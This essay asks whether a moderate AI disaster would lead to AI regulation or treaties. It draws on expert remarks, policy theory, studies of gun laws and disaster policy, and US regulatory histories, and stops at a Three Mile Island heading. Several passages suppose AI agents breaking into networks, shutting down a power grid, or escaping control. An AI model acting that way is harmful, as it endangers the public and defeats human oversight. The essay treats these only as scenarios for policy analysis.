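# Whether a moderate AI disaster would lead to stronger regulation or international coordination

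## The claim and its parts

Many people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) expect governments to adopt strong rules for it only after it has done serious harm. Some of them think a moderate AI disaster would push governments to regulate AI at home or coordinate with each other, and that the new rules would then prevent a larger catastrophe. A moderate AI disaster is an event in which AI causes serious harm, such as deaths or large economic loss, but from which society recovers. The larger catastrophe would be far worse, and could go as far as human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over AI. A person who believes this may spend this year drafting a treaty to propose after the disaster, rather than lobbying for a law now.

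### How people state the claim in public

People usually make the claim by comparison with Chernobyl, the Soviet nuclear power plant where a reactor exploded in April 1986 and spread fallout across Europe. In November 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024 for work on neural networks, told *The Guardian* that "either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl", and that this "may be enough to make people really pay attention" (Landymore, 2026, *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*). He described an AI-powered attack on an energy system, which would not necessarily involve a nuclear accident but would cause a massive brownout and take down power grids or the world financial system for an extended period. He thought humanity could recover and leaders would take notice.

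Hinton was referring to leaders "other than Trump". That is a large exception because the United States hosts many of the biggest AI companies, and a disaster that spurred every other government to act would change little for them. Hinton cited AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that had broken into government and corporate networks in 2026 as grounds for worry, but he predicted only that leaders would pay attention and did not predict any particular law.

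Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, passed on a blunter version of the claim early in 2026. NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* quotes him as saying that the heads of leading AI companies admit the danger in private. By his account, one of them considered a "Chernobyl-scale disaster" the best case because it would push governments to regulate. Russell did not name this person, so the remark shows that one company head probably said something of the kind but reveals little about what the industry believes. Calling such a disaster the best case also does not mean that the person thought it likely.

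In the remarks NDTV quotes, Russell asks governments to examine the risks now and set an acceptable level for each. NDTV summarizes him as saying that only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl could jolt world leaders into action, which goes further than those remarks. In other remarks from the same period, reported by Fortune (2026), he called it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies gamble with everyone's life.

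Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) give the fullest statement of the claim in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published in March by Chatham House, a policy institute in London. They start from the failure of diplomacy so far. They consider binding coordination close to impossible at present, above all on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A binding agreement is a treaty or law that creates legal duties, unlike a pledge or declaration. The United States can regulate its companies at home, so it has no incentive to constrain them by treaty. China cannot accept outside inspectors with access to confidential model weights, the learned numbers in a trained model. Both countries are in a race, in which each developer or state fears losing if it slows down while rivals do not. Regulators are also short of money. Wilkinson and colleagues cite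 industry estimates that the largest cloud companies will have $527 billion in capital spending in 2026; Britain committed £100 million over two years when it set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023.

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that a crisis could break the deadlock because it shortens the time leaders have to decide, weakens those who would veto action and makes coordination look like the way out. Political scientists call such an opening a policy window, a short period when a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide, so that a large policy change can pass. It closes when attention moves elsewhere or the old interests regroup. Wilkinson and colleagues hedge the argument heavily, writing that their paper "does not claim that crises are desirable" and warning that a world that waits for a crisis without preparing will get rules of some kind, quite possibly bad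 ones.

Wilkinson and colleagues cite Chernobyl as a precedent, but they closely study three other crises: the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic. Each drew a substantial official response, though the response to COVID-19 was disjointed. Cases like these can show how a response unfolds once it starts, but not how often a disaster brings no response, which Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge happens.

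People mean different things by "Chernobyl" in these statements. Hinton means an event of a certain size, terrible but recoverable. The company head means an event that forces governments to regulate. Wilkinson and colleagues mean a legal precedent, since binding conventions on nuclear safety followed the accident. An AI disaster could match Chernobyl in one of these respects but not the others.

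### What counts as a moderate disaster

A disaster is "moderate" here in comparison with extinction, however much its victims suffer. A ten-day blackout that kills several hundred people would count, and so would an AI-assisted epidemic that kills a million, provided that society recovers. One wrongful arrest after a face-recognition error would not. This range complicates the claim, because an event at the low end may be too small to prompt legislation, and one at the high end may leave governments too overwhelmed to regulate anything. It is also impossible to be sure beforehand that a disaster will stay moderate.

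The event must also have the right cause. AI has to have made a real difference, so that without it the harm would not have happened or would have been much smaller. Wilkinson and colleagues, following the 2025 International AI Safety Report, sort possible crises into three groups:

- Malicious use, in which people deploy AI to do harm, for example to engineer a pathogen or attack a state's infrastructure.
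- Malfunction, in which AI does harm that no user intended, as when an autonomous weapon misidentifies a target and sets off a conflict.
- Systemic failure, which comes from dependence on AI, as when banks, hospitals and food distributors all rely on a few model providers that go down together.

Some malfunctions would amount to loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot promptly stop. The distinction matters because people choose remedies to fit the cause they see. Hinton's blackout could cause the same harm whether AI systems acted on their own or people directed them. But after an attack by people, a government might go after the attackers and harden the grid, whereas an attack that no human ordered would make people ask whether anyone should be building such systems.

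The claim depends on the disaster being what political scientists call a focusing event, which is a sudden, harmful, widely known event that puts a problem on the policy agenda. People would have to notice the harm and attribute it to AI. Even a huge harm can pass unnoticed, and everyone can notice a harm but miss AI's part in it. Attribution means establishing, or persuading people, that AI caused an event, and either can happen without the other. Investigators may agree on the cause while most of the public believes something else, and the public may blame AI for an outage it didn't cause. If AI helped someone design a virus and everyone took it for a natural one, nobody would learn anything about AI from the disaster.

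People often confuse moderate AI disasters with other events that might also change minds. An example of a moderate disaster would be an AI agent that helps run a power grid shutting down half the network for ten days in January. People would die in unheated homes, and banks would close.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck or late intervention. In this case, the agent issues the same commands, but a night-shift engineer notices and cuts the agent's connection with two minutes to spare.

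In a capability demonstration, researchers show a committee of legislators that the agent can black out a simulated copy of the grid, without putting any real customers in danger.

Harm can also accumulate slowly. The agent postpones a little too much maintenance every year, outages lengthen, and over a decade more people die than in the January blackout, but not on any single day that could be identified as the date of the disaster.

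Any of these could be a warning shot, meaning an event, harmful or not, that makes a larger future danger from AI credible to people who can act on it. Whether an event is a warning shot depends on what those people come to believe, so the physical facts alone cannot settle it. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, writing about Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023, says that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Gwern observes that the same behaviour strikes one person as an alarm and another as a minor bug that a patch will fix. A moderate disaster is defined by its harm, so it can kill many people without being a warning shot.

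### The six parts

The claim bundles together six statements, and a person can believe some of them without the rest.

1. Disasters bring national rules. After a serious accident a government passes laws, or gives regulators powers, that it would not otherwise have adopted at that time.
2. Disasters bring international agreements. States accept binding duties towards each other, which is harder, because a state in a race will want to know what its rivals are giving up and how anyone would check.
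3. Without a disaster, strong rules will not come. "Strong" means rules that actually limit how companies build or deploy frontier AI. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that most existing efforts stop at transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint.
4. A smaller AI disaster would precede a larger one and leave time to act. The order alone is not enough, since a blackout that comes a week before the larger catastrophe helps nobody.
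5. People would read it as a warning about AI. They would have to accept that AI caused the harm and also that worse could follow, when they might prefer to blame a careless utility or a foreign enemy.
6. The response would reduce the larger danger. A government could react vigorously and still regulate the wrong thing, or decide that it needs more powerful AI for its own defence.

For a moderate disaster to prevent a larger catastrophe, it has to come in time, people have to draw the lesson, governments have to act on it (alone or jointly), and their action has to help. Each step can be fairly likely while all four together are unlikely. If, for illustration, each had a 70 per cent chance of happening given that the earlier ones had happened, all four would happen about 24 per cent of the time (0.7⁴). The same factor may also affect several steps. For example, a clear record of what the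 AI did could make people more likely to draw the lesson and governments more likely to pass a well-aimed law.

Unlike the rest of the list, the statement that strong rules will not come without a disaster compares what would happen with a disaster to what would happen without one. If this statement is false, the disaster would have been unnecessary even if everything else in the list were true, because governments could have adopted the same rules without it.

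None of the public statements covers the whole list. Hinton predicts that a smaller disaster will happen soon and says that people "may" pay attention. The company head, as Russell tells it, mentioned regulation but nothing beyond it. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that a crisis could bring binding international rules and that such rules may be impossible without one, but they leave open whether the rules would be good.

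### Prediction, strategy and value judgement

Someone who says that "it will take a disaster" may be predicting that a moderate disaster will happen and lead to stronger regulation or international coordination. They may also be recommending a strategy of waiting for the disaster and saving effort and political capital until then, or judging that the disaster would be good on balance. A person can accept the prediction and reject the other two claims. A structural engineer, for example, can expect the next earthquake to improve the building code, still press for a better code today, and be horrified at the idea of welcoming the earthquake.

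Hinton makes the prediction but rejects the strategy. Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, places him firmly among those who want to slow AI down quickly. He told her that he sees a "significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity, and that people could still do a lot to prevent it but aren't putting in nearly enough effort.

The prediction alone doesn't justify waiting for a disaster. Waiting makes sense only if earlier effort would achieve little and those who waited would be ready to use the political opportunity when it came. Wilkinson and colleagues accept much of the prediction, but they conclude that governments should draft treaty frameworks and give AI safety institutes formal crisis powers before anything goes wrong.

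The value judgement also needs a moral premise that the chance of saving many lives later can outweigh lives lost now. The company head's remark comes closest to this premise, but it is ambiguous. A person can call an outcome the best of several bad ones without wishing for it, and wishing for a disaster is different from letting one happen.

### Who accepts the claim and who rejects it

The claim in some form appeals mostly to people who take extreme risks from AI seriously and think that ordinary politics has stalled. Hinton fits this description, as does Russell's company head. Wilkinson and colleagues do too, but they have more reservations because they think the outcome depends entirely on preparation. The claim's critics disagree with one another at least as much as with its supporters.

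Some critics doubt that there is a larger catastrophe to prevent. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball treats the idea that AI could destroy humanity as a story imposed by the AI industry. A reader who agrees with Ball could still expect a blackout to bring new laws, and welcome them for ordinary reasons of public safety. Another reader who shares Ball's doubts but has high hopes for AI might expect the same laws and dread them as an overreaction.

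Other critics believe in the larger danger but still reject the claim. Gwern expects people to explain each incident away. Much early writing on AI safety assumed that the first AI system capable of a real disaster would also be capable of the final one, leaving no smaller disaster to learn from. Campaigners for an immediate halt to frontier development tend to object most to waiting for a disaster. They think the existing evidence is sufficient and suspect that a public that did not already understand the danger would make little sense of the disaster. Russell is close to this group. He relayed the company head's remark while urging governments to act before any such disaster.

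## How disasters change policy, and how often

The belief that an AI disaster would bring strong rules is a special case of an older belief that governments reform after disasters. Political scientists have explained fairly well how a disaster can lead to a new law, but they have found it much harder to show that disasters usually lead to one.

### From event to law

A legislature can attend to only a few problems at a time. To learn how problems get that attention, the American political scientist John Kingdon conducted 247 interviews in the late 1970s with officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and researchers who worked on health and transport. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three parallel processes, which he called streams.

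- In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as a problem that government ought to deal with. Statistics can persuade them, and so can complaints or a crash.
- In the policy stream, specialists draft and criticise proposals, often for years before anyone with power wants one. A proposal survives if it looks workable, suits the values of the people who would vote for it and doesn't cost too much.
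- In the politics stream, elections change who holds office, the public mood shifts, and organised interests gain or lose strength.

The streams mostly move independently. A big change becomes likely when somebody joins all three during a policy window. Kingdon called these people policy entrepreneurs. A senator, lobbyist or civil servant may spend years on a proposal and then wait for a problem to attach it to, so the proposal often exists before the problem it ends up solving.

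Kingdon thought a crisis rarely puts an issue on the policy agenda by itself. Usually, it has to confirm a worry people already had, or similar events have to follow it so that people can't dismiss it as a fluke.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines a focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare and harmful, concentrates its harm on a place or a group, and becomes known to the public and to policymakers at about the same time. Because the news reaches everyone together, officials and companies have no chance to settle on a story first. Groups that wanted change gain an audience, and those that preferred to keep the subject quiet have to defend themselves in public.

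Birkland compared congressional debate after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Hurricanes did enormous damage but prompted relatively little policy debate, largely because no organised group of experts and advocates was pressing for better policy. Earthquakes had such a group, made up of seismologists and engineers. AI also has one, which includes Wilkinson and colleagues, who have called for draft treaties.

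### One blackout, two outcomes

Kingdon's model can be applied to two versions of the ten-day January blackout, in which an AI agent shuts down half of a country's grid. The death toll, the government and the public anger are the same in both versions.

In the first version, a senator's staff drafted a bill two years before the blackout that would require an independent test before an AI agent may control grid equipment, and a physical switch that lets engineers cut the agent off. The bill died in committee, but by then economists had estimated its cost, lawyers had settled which agency would enforce it, and the senator had dropped the clause that grid operators hated most. On the fourth day of the blackout, she appears on television holding the bill. At a hearing the following week, the head of the utility says the company can accept it. The government faces an election in the autumn and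 wants a bill to sign, and this one passes in week nine.

In the second version, nobody has drafted anything in advance. On the fourth day, three ministers promise action, but each means something different: a ban on foreign software, more reserve power stations, or a new agency for AI. The hearing takes place on the same date as in the first version, but the legislators spend it asking witnesses what to do, and the witnesses disagree. The government appoints a commission, which reports after fourteen months. By then the newspapers are mostly covering the budget, and the utilities can point to a voluntary code they have written. The legislature compensates households and tells the energy regulator to issue guidance.

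Only the policy stream differed. The first outcome isn't necessarily good, because during a policy window a proposal that is ready has an advantage over one that fits the problem better. The senator's bill covers power grids because she worked on them. If the agent failed because of how its developer trained it, the same developer's agents in hospitals and banks would keep operating unchanged.

Politics can also block a bill that was prepared in advance. If the government had won office by promising to free AI companies from regulation, the senator's bill might well fail again, and some other finished proposal might pass instead, perhaps one that lets utilities buy a second AI system to monitor the first.

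### Fading attention and sudden change

In the first version, people hurry because they expect attention to fade. The economist Anthony Downs described how attention fades in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). At first, experts know about a problem but the public does not care. Then a dramatic event alarms people, who are also confident that society can fix the problem if it tries. Next, they learn what the fix would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Interest declines as some people lose heart and others get bored. From then on, the issue gets only occasional attention.

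Downs thought only some issues follow this pattern, most likely those that most people do not suffer from day to day and whose causes benefit a majority or a powerful minority. Restricting AI after a blackout would fit fairly well, since many of the people who lost power would also be using AI at work. Downs also noticed that agencies and programmes created during the alarm tend to outlast it. They then have to do most of their work after public attention has faded, when the companies they regulate may be almost the only ones still following it.

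In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that policy on most subjects barely changes for years and then changes a great deal at once. During the quiet years, a small circle of officials, companies and legislators controls the subject, protected by a favourable public image, and complaints accumulate with little effect. When that image worsens, courts, other committees or state governments claim authority over the subject, the circle loses control, and policy may change more in two years than it had in the previous twenty. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology. They later found a similar pattern in American government budgets, with many tiny changes, a few huge ones and not much in between.

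If they are right, the effect of a disaster depends heavily on the pressure that built up before it. The same accident could change nothing in one decade and overturn a whole system of policy in the next. The average effect in a statistical study of many disasters could therefore be close to zero even if one or two of them had enormous effects.

A new law also does not prove that anyone understood the disaster. In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland separated attention, legal change and learning. Hearings and news coverage are signs of attention. Legal change means a new statute or regulation. Learning requires evidence that policymakers better understood why the disaster happened and changed policy for that reason. A legislature can respond to a disaster by passing measures its members already wanted, without learning anything. An inspectorate can learn a lot and change its checklists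 without any new law. The claim that disasters bring national rules is only about legal change. Those rules will reduce the danger of a larger catastrophe only if somebody learned something from the disaster or happened to choose the right measures.

### Bills and votes after mass shootings

Mass shootings in the United States are an unusually good test of how disasters change policy because they are sudden, strike some states and not others, and are numerous enough to analyze statistically. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020), by Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin, examines more than 20,000 gun bills that state legislatures considered between 1989 and 2014, about 3,200 of which became law. It compares changes in a state's gun legislation in the year after a mass shooting with those in other states and years.

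A mass shooting raised the number of gun bills introduced in the state where it happened by about 15 per cent. Per death, its effect on bills was about 66 times that of ordinary gun homicides. Far more Americans die in ordinary homicides, so the total number of deaths evidently did not move legislators to write bills, which fits Birkland's account well.

The results for enacted laws give less support to the idea that disasters bring restrictions. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws that loosened gun restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a mass shooting. Where Democrats controlled it, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin found no significant effect on enacted laws, so the study doesn't show that Democratic legislatures tighten gun laws after shootings, as people sometimes claim. Legislators who believe that armed citizens stop killers see looser rules as a safety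 measure. Similarly, a government that thinks the main danger in AI is falling behind a rival could respond to an AI disaster by building more AI.

Advocates may have become better prepared since then. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that supporters of stricter gun control had organised, and that he expected them to have specific policies ready each time the issue made news. Kingdon called such advocates policy entrepreneurs. If Poliquin is right, figures that stop in 2014 may understate how much a shooting now affects gun policy in states where Democrats govern.

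A newer study, *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?* (Chen and Kappelman, 2025), found no evidence that shootings change legislators' votes. Chen and Kappelman used the voting records of 14,585 state legislators from 2011 to 2022 to place each on a scale from permissive to restrictive. They then compared how far legislators who had a mass shooting in their district moved on that scale with how far legislators who never had one moved over the same period. The sample covered 53 shootings and 90 affected legislators.

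The affected legislators hardly changed how they voted. The estimated shift was about 0.03 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely legislators differ), and the statistical uncertainty makes a shift larger than about 0.2 unlikely. There was no detectable shift after school shootings or after shootings that killed nine or more people. The affected districts also didn't go on to elect representatives who voted differently.

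Chen and Kappelman also interviewed five California legislators whose districts had suffered shootings. Several said they wanted to use the moment. One Republican said party leaders had warned that every tweet about gun control would add a million dollars to the cost of defending the seat. Chen and Kappelman could not confirm the warning, but they verified that the legislator posted nothing about a gun proposal for 181 days.

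The study's design removes any change that legislators across the country make in the same year, so it measures only the extra effect of a shooting being nearby. If a massacre influenced every legislator equally, the estimate would still be zero. The study therefore provides little evidence about an AI disaster such as a blackout across half a country, which would leave few legislators unaffected. It is still evidence against the idea that personal closeness to a tragedy weakens party loyalty.

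The two studies are compatible. A shooting can change what legislators vote on without much changing how they vote. If so, the outcome depends on which party already has the majority, and the policy response to an AI disaster would depend a good deal on whether parties had already taken fixed sides on AI.

### Relief comes more easily than prevention

A government can also respond energetically to a disaster without preventing the next one. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined data on election results, disaster damage and federal spending in American counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood control.

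Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, and Healy and Malhotra estimate that it gained one additional vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending brought no detectable gain in votes, although each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

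Another of their results is more relevant to whether disasters lead to prevention. Relief spending in a county rose with the damage it had suffered, but preparedness spending did not rise significantly, even though federal policy for part of the period set aside some preparedness money for places that disasters had recently hit.

Healy and Malhotra wrote that voters seemed to be interested only in disaster relief, not prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, disagree. Of the 2,932 American adults they surveyed in 2021, 69 per cent said the government should put prevention first, and 20 per cent said relief. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention. Because people may not vote the way they answer surveys, Gilens and colleagues also looked at real ballot measures on disaster prevention, and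 found that voters passed them about as often as other measures.

Both findings can be true if voters like prevention but seldom hear about it. The news covers presidents handing out aid, but rarely covers preventive work such as building culverts. Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that legislators typically think people care more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one. On this view, the obstacle is poor information among both voters and politicians, which advocates could help correct.

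The comparison with AI is loose because taxpayers pay for preparedness, whereas companies would pay much of the cost of an AI safety rule, at least at first, and would lobby against it. But after a blackout caused by AI, a government would have the same easy option of compensating people quickly, taking the credit and leaving the rules for frontier AI unchanged.

Comparisons between countries are no more encouraging. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, examined whether, among 85 countries, those that had unusually frequent or severe floods, storms, earthquakes and other hazards between 2007 and 2011 later improved their policies for reducing disaster risk. They compared each country's hazards with its own history, going back as far as 1970. They measured policy using the scores, from 1 to 5, that governments had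 reported to the United Nations for 22 kinds of activity.

The study found almost no relationship between how hard a country was hit and how much it improved, with hard-hit countries improving slightly less. Chile and Japan both suffered economic losses far above their long-run averages, but Chile then reported one of the largest improvements of any country, while Japan, whose losses included the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, reported none.

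These scores are rough because governments assessed themselves. The study also used the scores from 2007 to 2011 as its starting point, so if a country had a flood in 2008 and reformed within a year, its starting score would already include some of the reform. The study could therefore miss the fastest responses, which are the ones the theory of policy windows predicts. It is better evidence against slow, steady learning from disasters than against a quick burst of legislation.

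### When the disaster does not quite happen

People could learn from near misses with much less harm than from disasters, but research suggests they often don't. In Dillon and Tinsley (2008), *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, students and NASA staff judged a manager whose space mission had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. They rated the lucky manager much as they rated the successful one. Dillon and Tinsley argue that people count a near miss as a success and feel safer afterward, even when they have no reason to think the odds have improved.

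The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen went on to underestimate the danger and take greater risks. In an article on PreventionWeb, the researchers call this the resilient reading and contrast it with a vulnerable reading, in which people see the near miss as evidence that the system is weak. They give the example of a hurricane that weakens just before it reaches a city. Residents can conclude that the next one might not weaken, or that forecasters exaggerate.

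If an engineer disconnects a power grid's AI agent with two minutes to spare, people can describe the event in the same two ways. The utility can say that its safeguards worked, or an inspector can say that the safeguard was one person who happened to be looking at the right screen. These experiments tested individuals rather than legislatures, but the utility will probably be the first to speak publicly, and its account will probably be the more reassuring one.

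Organisations can get better at recognising near misses. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of anomalies on uncrewed NASA missions from 1989 to 2010. The study found that the agency recognised more near misses when its leaders stressed both safety and the importance of the project. Organisations can only recognise near misses this way if somebody records the anomalies.

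### Why lists of disasters and laws mislead

People who argue that an AI disaster would lead to regulation usually list past accidents and the law each one is supposed to have produced. Even if every entry is accurate, readers may learn very little from the list about how often disasters lead to laws.

One reason is that people forget disasters that don't lead to laws. Chen and Kappelman's sample contains 53 mass shootings, each with at least four people killed, and few readers could name ten of them. Someone who starts from well-known laws and works back to their causes will miss the accidents that didn't lead to any. Suppose an industry had a hundred serious accidents, and a major law followed fifteen of them within two years. A list compiled from the laws would include only those fifteen, making it look as if every serious accident led to a law, when only 15 per cent did.

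Even 15 per cent would overstate the effect, because some of those laws would have passed anyway. If a major law also appeared in 10 per cent of comparable two-year periods without an accident, the accidents raised the chance by only five percentage points. The same problem arises in Nohrstedt and colleagues' data, where 63 of 85 countries reported better disaster policies in the second period than in the first, whether or not disasters had hit them hard in between. A writer who looked only at hard-hit countries could have found improvement in most of them and wrongly attributed it to the disasters.

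A single vivid case can mislead in the same way. After a gunman killed twenty children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in 2012, the local Republican state senator, John McKinney, helped pass a strict gun law, and his voting record shifted sharply. But Chen and Kappelman found that shifts this large were about as common among legislators with no shooting in their district. They argue that the size of the shift can't show that the massacre changed his mind, though it may have.

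If, as in Kingdon's model, a disaster gives a prepared proposal its chance to pass, then the laws that follow disasters will tend to be ones that people were already pushing, some of which would have passed anyway. Baumgartner and Jones thought that American support for nuclear power had begun to collapse years before the accident at Three Mile Island, which is often given as the cause. The better prepared the advocates are, the harder it is to tell what difference the disaster made. It may only have made a law pass sooner, although five years could matter a great deal for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

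One remedy is to start from the crises and trace what followed each one, whether or not policy changed. *Policy Shock* (2017), a volume edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener, comes closer to this than most lists do. Its ten case studies cover offshore oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in rich democracies. The responses range from cosmetic gestures that masked inaction, through disclosure rules and tighter standards, to the reorganisation of whole agencies. Countries also drew different conclusions from the same event. After Fukushima, Germany decided to close its reactors, while France kept most of its own. The editors recommend permanent expert bodies to investigate crises, so that the causes can be established before the political response is settled. The book shows well how responses differ, but its crises were all famous, so it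 can't be used to estimate how often ordinary accidents bring reform.

The statistical studies are biased toward frequent disasters such as floods, storms and shootings, because these happen often enough to count. A country that has had forty floods already has a flood policy and people whose job is to defend it. Chen and Kappelman suggest that when tragedies are so frequent, one more is rarely decisive. New regulation might meet less resistance after the first big disaster from a new technology, particularly if the parties have not yet taken sides, and Baumgartner and Jones's work suggests that large policy changes do occasionally happen. But there would also be fewer tested proposals and no experienced regulator to carry them out. Studies of floods and shootings can't settle which of these effects is stronger.

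## National laws after disasters

Case histories can show how particular laws came about, and comparing strong responses with weak ones gives some idea of why they differed. But because people mostly remember the disasters that led to laws, case histories cannot show how often this happens. The cases below are all from the United States, where many frontier AI companies are based.

### Steamboats: a weak law, then a better one

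In the early nineteenth century, steamboats carried most passengers on the Mississippi and Ohio rivers, and their boilers sometimes exploded. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate that steamboat explosions killed about 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848.

Congress paid attention mainly when one steamboat explosion killed many people. An explosion on the *Aetna* killed 13 in New York harbour in 1824, and a bill on high-pressure boilers soon failed in the House. An explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 near Memphis in 1830. A bill for federal inspections failed, but the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers exploded. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that water inside a boiler turned into explosive hydrogen.

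In early 1838, the Senate passed a steamboat safety bill that President Van Buren had asked for. The House passed it after the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati that April, killing 151 people. This first federal safety regulation was weak. It required inspectors to be skilled and to have no stake in making boilers or engines, but did not tell them what to check. Their only income was the $5 that the boat's owner paid for each inspection. Most just looked the boiler over, which could not reveal whether it would hold. The act also treated an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages.

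Congress took another fourteen years to pass a better law. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* reports seven explosions and more than 700 deaths in the eight months before it passed. The act required inspectors to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Inspectors also licensed engineers and pilots, and could put a safety valve where the crew could not tamper with it. Congress barred customs officers from issuing papers to any passenger steamer that had not complied, and required a life preserver or float for every passenger.

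Steamboat owners in the east tended to oppose the 1852 act, but western owners wanted the inspection system changed, partly so that the government would pay for inspections. Owners also persuaded Congress to drop the rule that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence.

Langlois and colleagues measured the effect of both laws on the number of explosions per million person-miles travelled by passengers and crew. The 1838 act had no measurable effect, but the rate fell sharply after the 1852 act. From the earlier trend, they projected 0.0095 explosions per million person-miles in 1853, and the actual figure was 0.0022. Over the eight years to 1860, the actual rate averaged about 63 per cent below the projection.

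But steamboats were already getting safer. Explosions per mile fell by about three-quarters between 1837 and 1851, when there was first no law and then an ineffective one. By 1860, the projected rate had fallen to 0.0037, so the law's apparent advantage had shrunk. Better pumps and water gauges also spread around 1850 and may account for some of the drop after 1852. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research and its publication may have helped more than regulation did, which is plausible, but their statistics measured only the effects of the laws.

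### Poisoned medicine and thalidomide

The American drug law of 1906 was out of date by the 1930s, and Congress began considering a replacement in 1933. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, writes that by 1937 the two sides had resolved most of their disagreements, but the bill had stalled.

In the autumn of 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity, and no law required toxicity testing. More than 100 people in 15 states died, many of them children with sore throats.

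The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists and recovered most of the 240 gallons. It could seize the product only because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal power to recover it. Massengill's owner said he felt no responsibility. The FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, was already pressing for a new law, and he used the absurd misbranding charge to show the public what the existing law lacked.

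President Roosevelt signed the new law on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the deaths. Its central requirement was that a company apply to the FDA with evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, according to *1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FDCA)*, an account by the USP, which sets standards for medicines. The FDA credits the outcry with both reshaping the bill's drug provisions and getting it passed. So the deaths probably changed the law's content as well as its timing, although some new drug law would likely have passed within a few years anyway.

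Earlier drug deaths had not had this effect. Campbell reminded the public that dinitrophenol, another new drug, had killed and blinded people for years, and that cinchophen, which doctors often recommended, had fatally damaged patients' livers. The elixir killed people within weeks, and investigators could trace every bottle to one company.

The 1938 law, passed after the elixir deaths, allowed the FDA to keep thalidomide out of American pharmacies at the time. The sedative, which went on sale in West Germany in the 1950s, caused birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA reviewer, kept rejecting the manufacturer's safety data as incomplete. But Tantibanchachai reports in *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* that the company had already given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 American doctors for loosely supervised trials.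 About 20,000 patients took them, including at least 207 who were pregnant, and 17 later reported babies with deformities.

Clarke recounts in *50 Years Ago* that Senator Estes Kefauver had been calling for tighter drug laws for about two years, but few people had listened. Lenz, a German paediatrician, publicly warned about thalidomide in November 1961, and many countries had banned it by March 1962, but Congress still did not act. In July 1962, with his bill losing momentum, Kefauver alerted the press. Congress passed a version of the bill that October.

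The new law required companies to prove through well-controlled studies that a drug worked, in addition to showing that it was safe. A drug could no longer go on sale merely because the FDA had failed to object in time. Companies also had to tell the FDA about planned trials and report adverse effects.

The law's rules on trials would have limited the careless distribution of thalidomide tablets to doctors. But the requirement to prove effectiveness would not have stopped the drug, because it did work as a sedative. Kefauver had originally aimed to lower drug prices as well. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, notes that most of the provisions to increase price competition had been dropped by the time the bill passed.

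It is also hard to say whether the 1962 law did more good than harm. The FDA approved an average of 46.2 new drugs a year before the law and 15.7 a year in the decade after it. Critics such as the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the law kept good drugs from patients and cost them more than it saved. Supporters can reply that many of the drugs it kept off the market were useless.

### Three Mile Island

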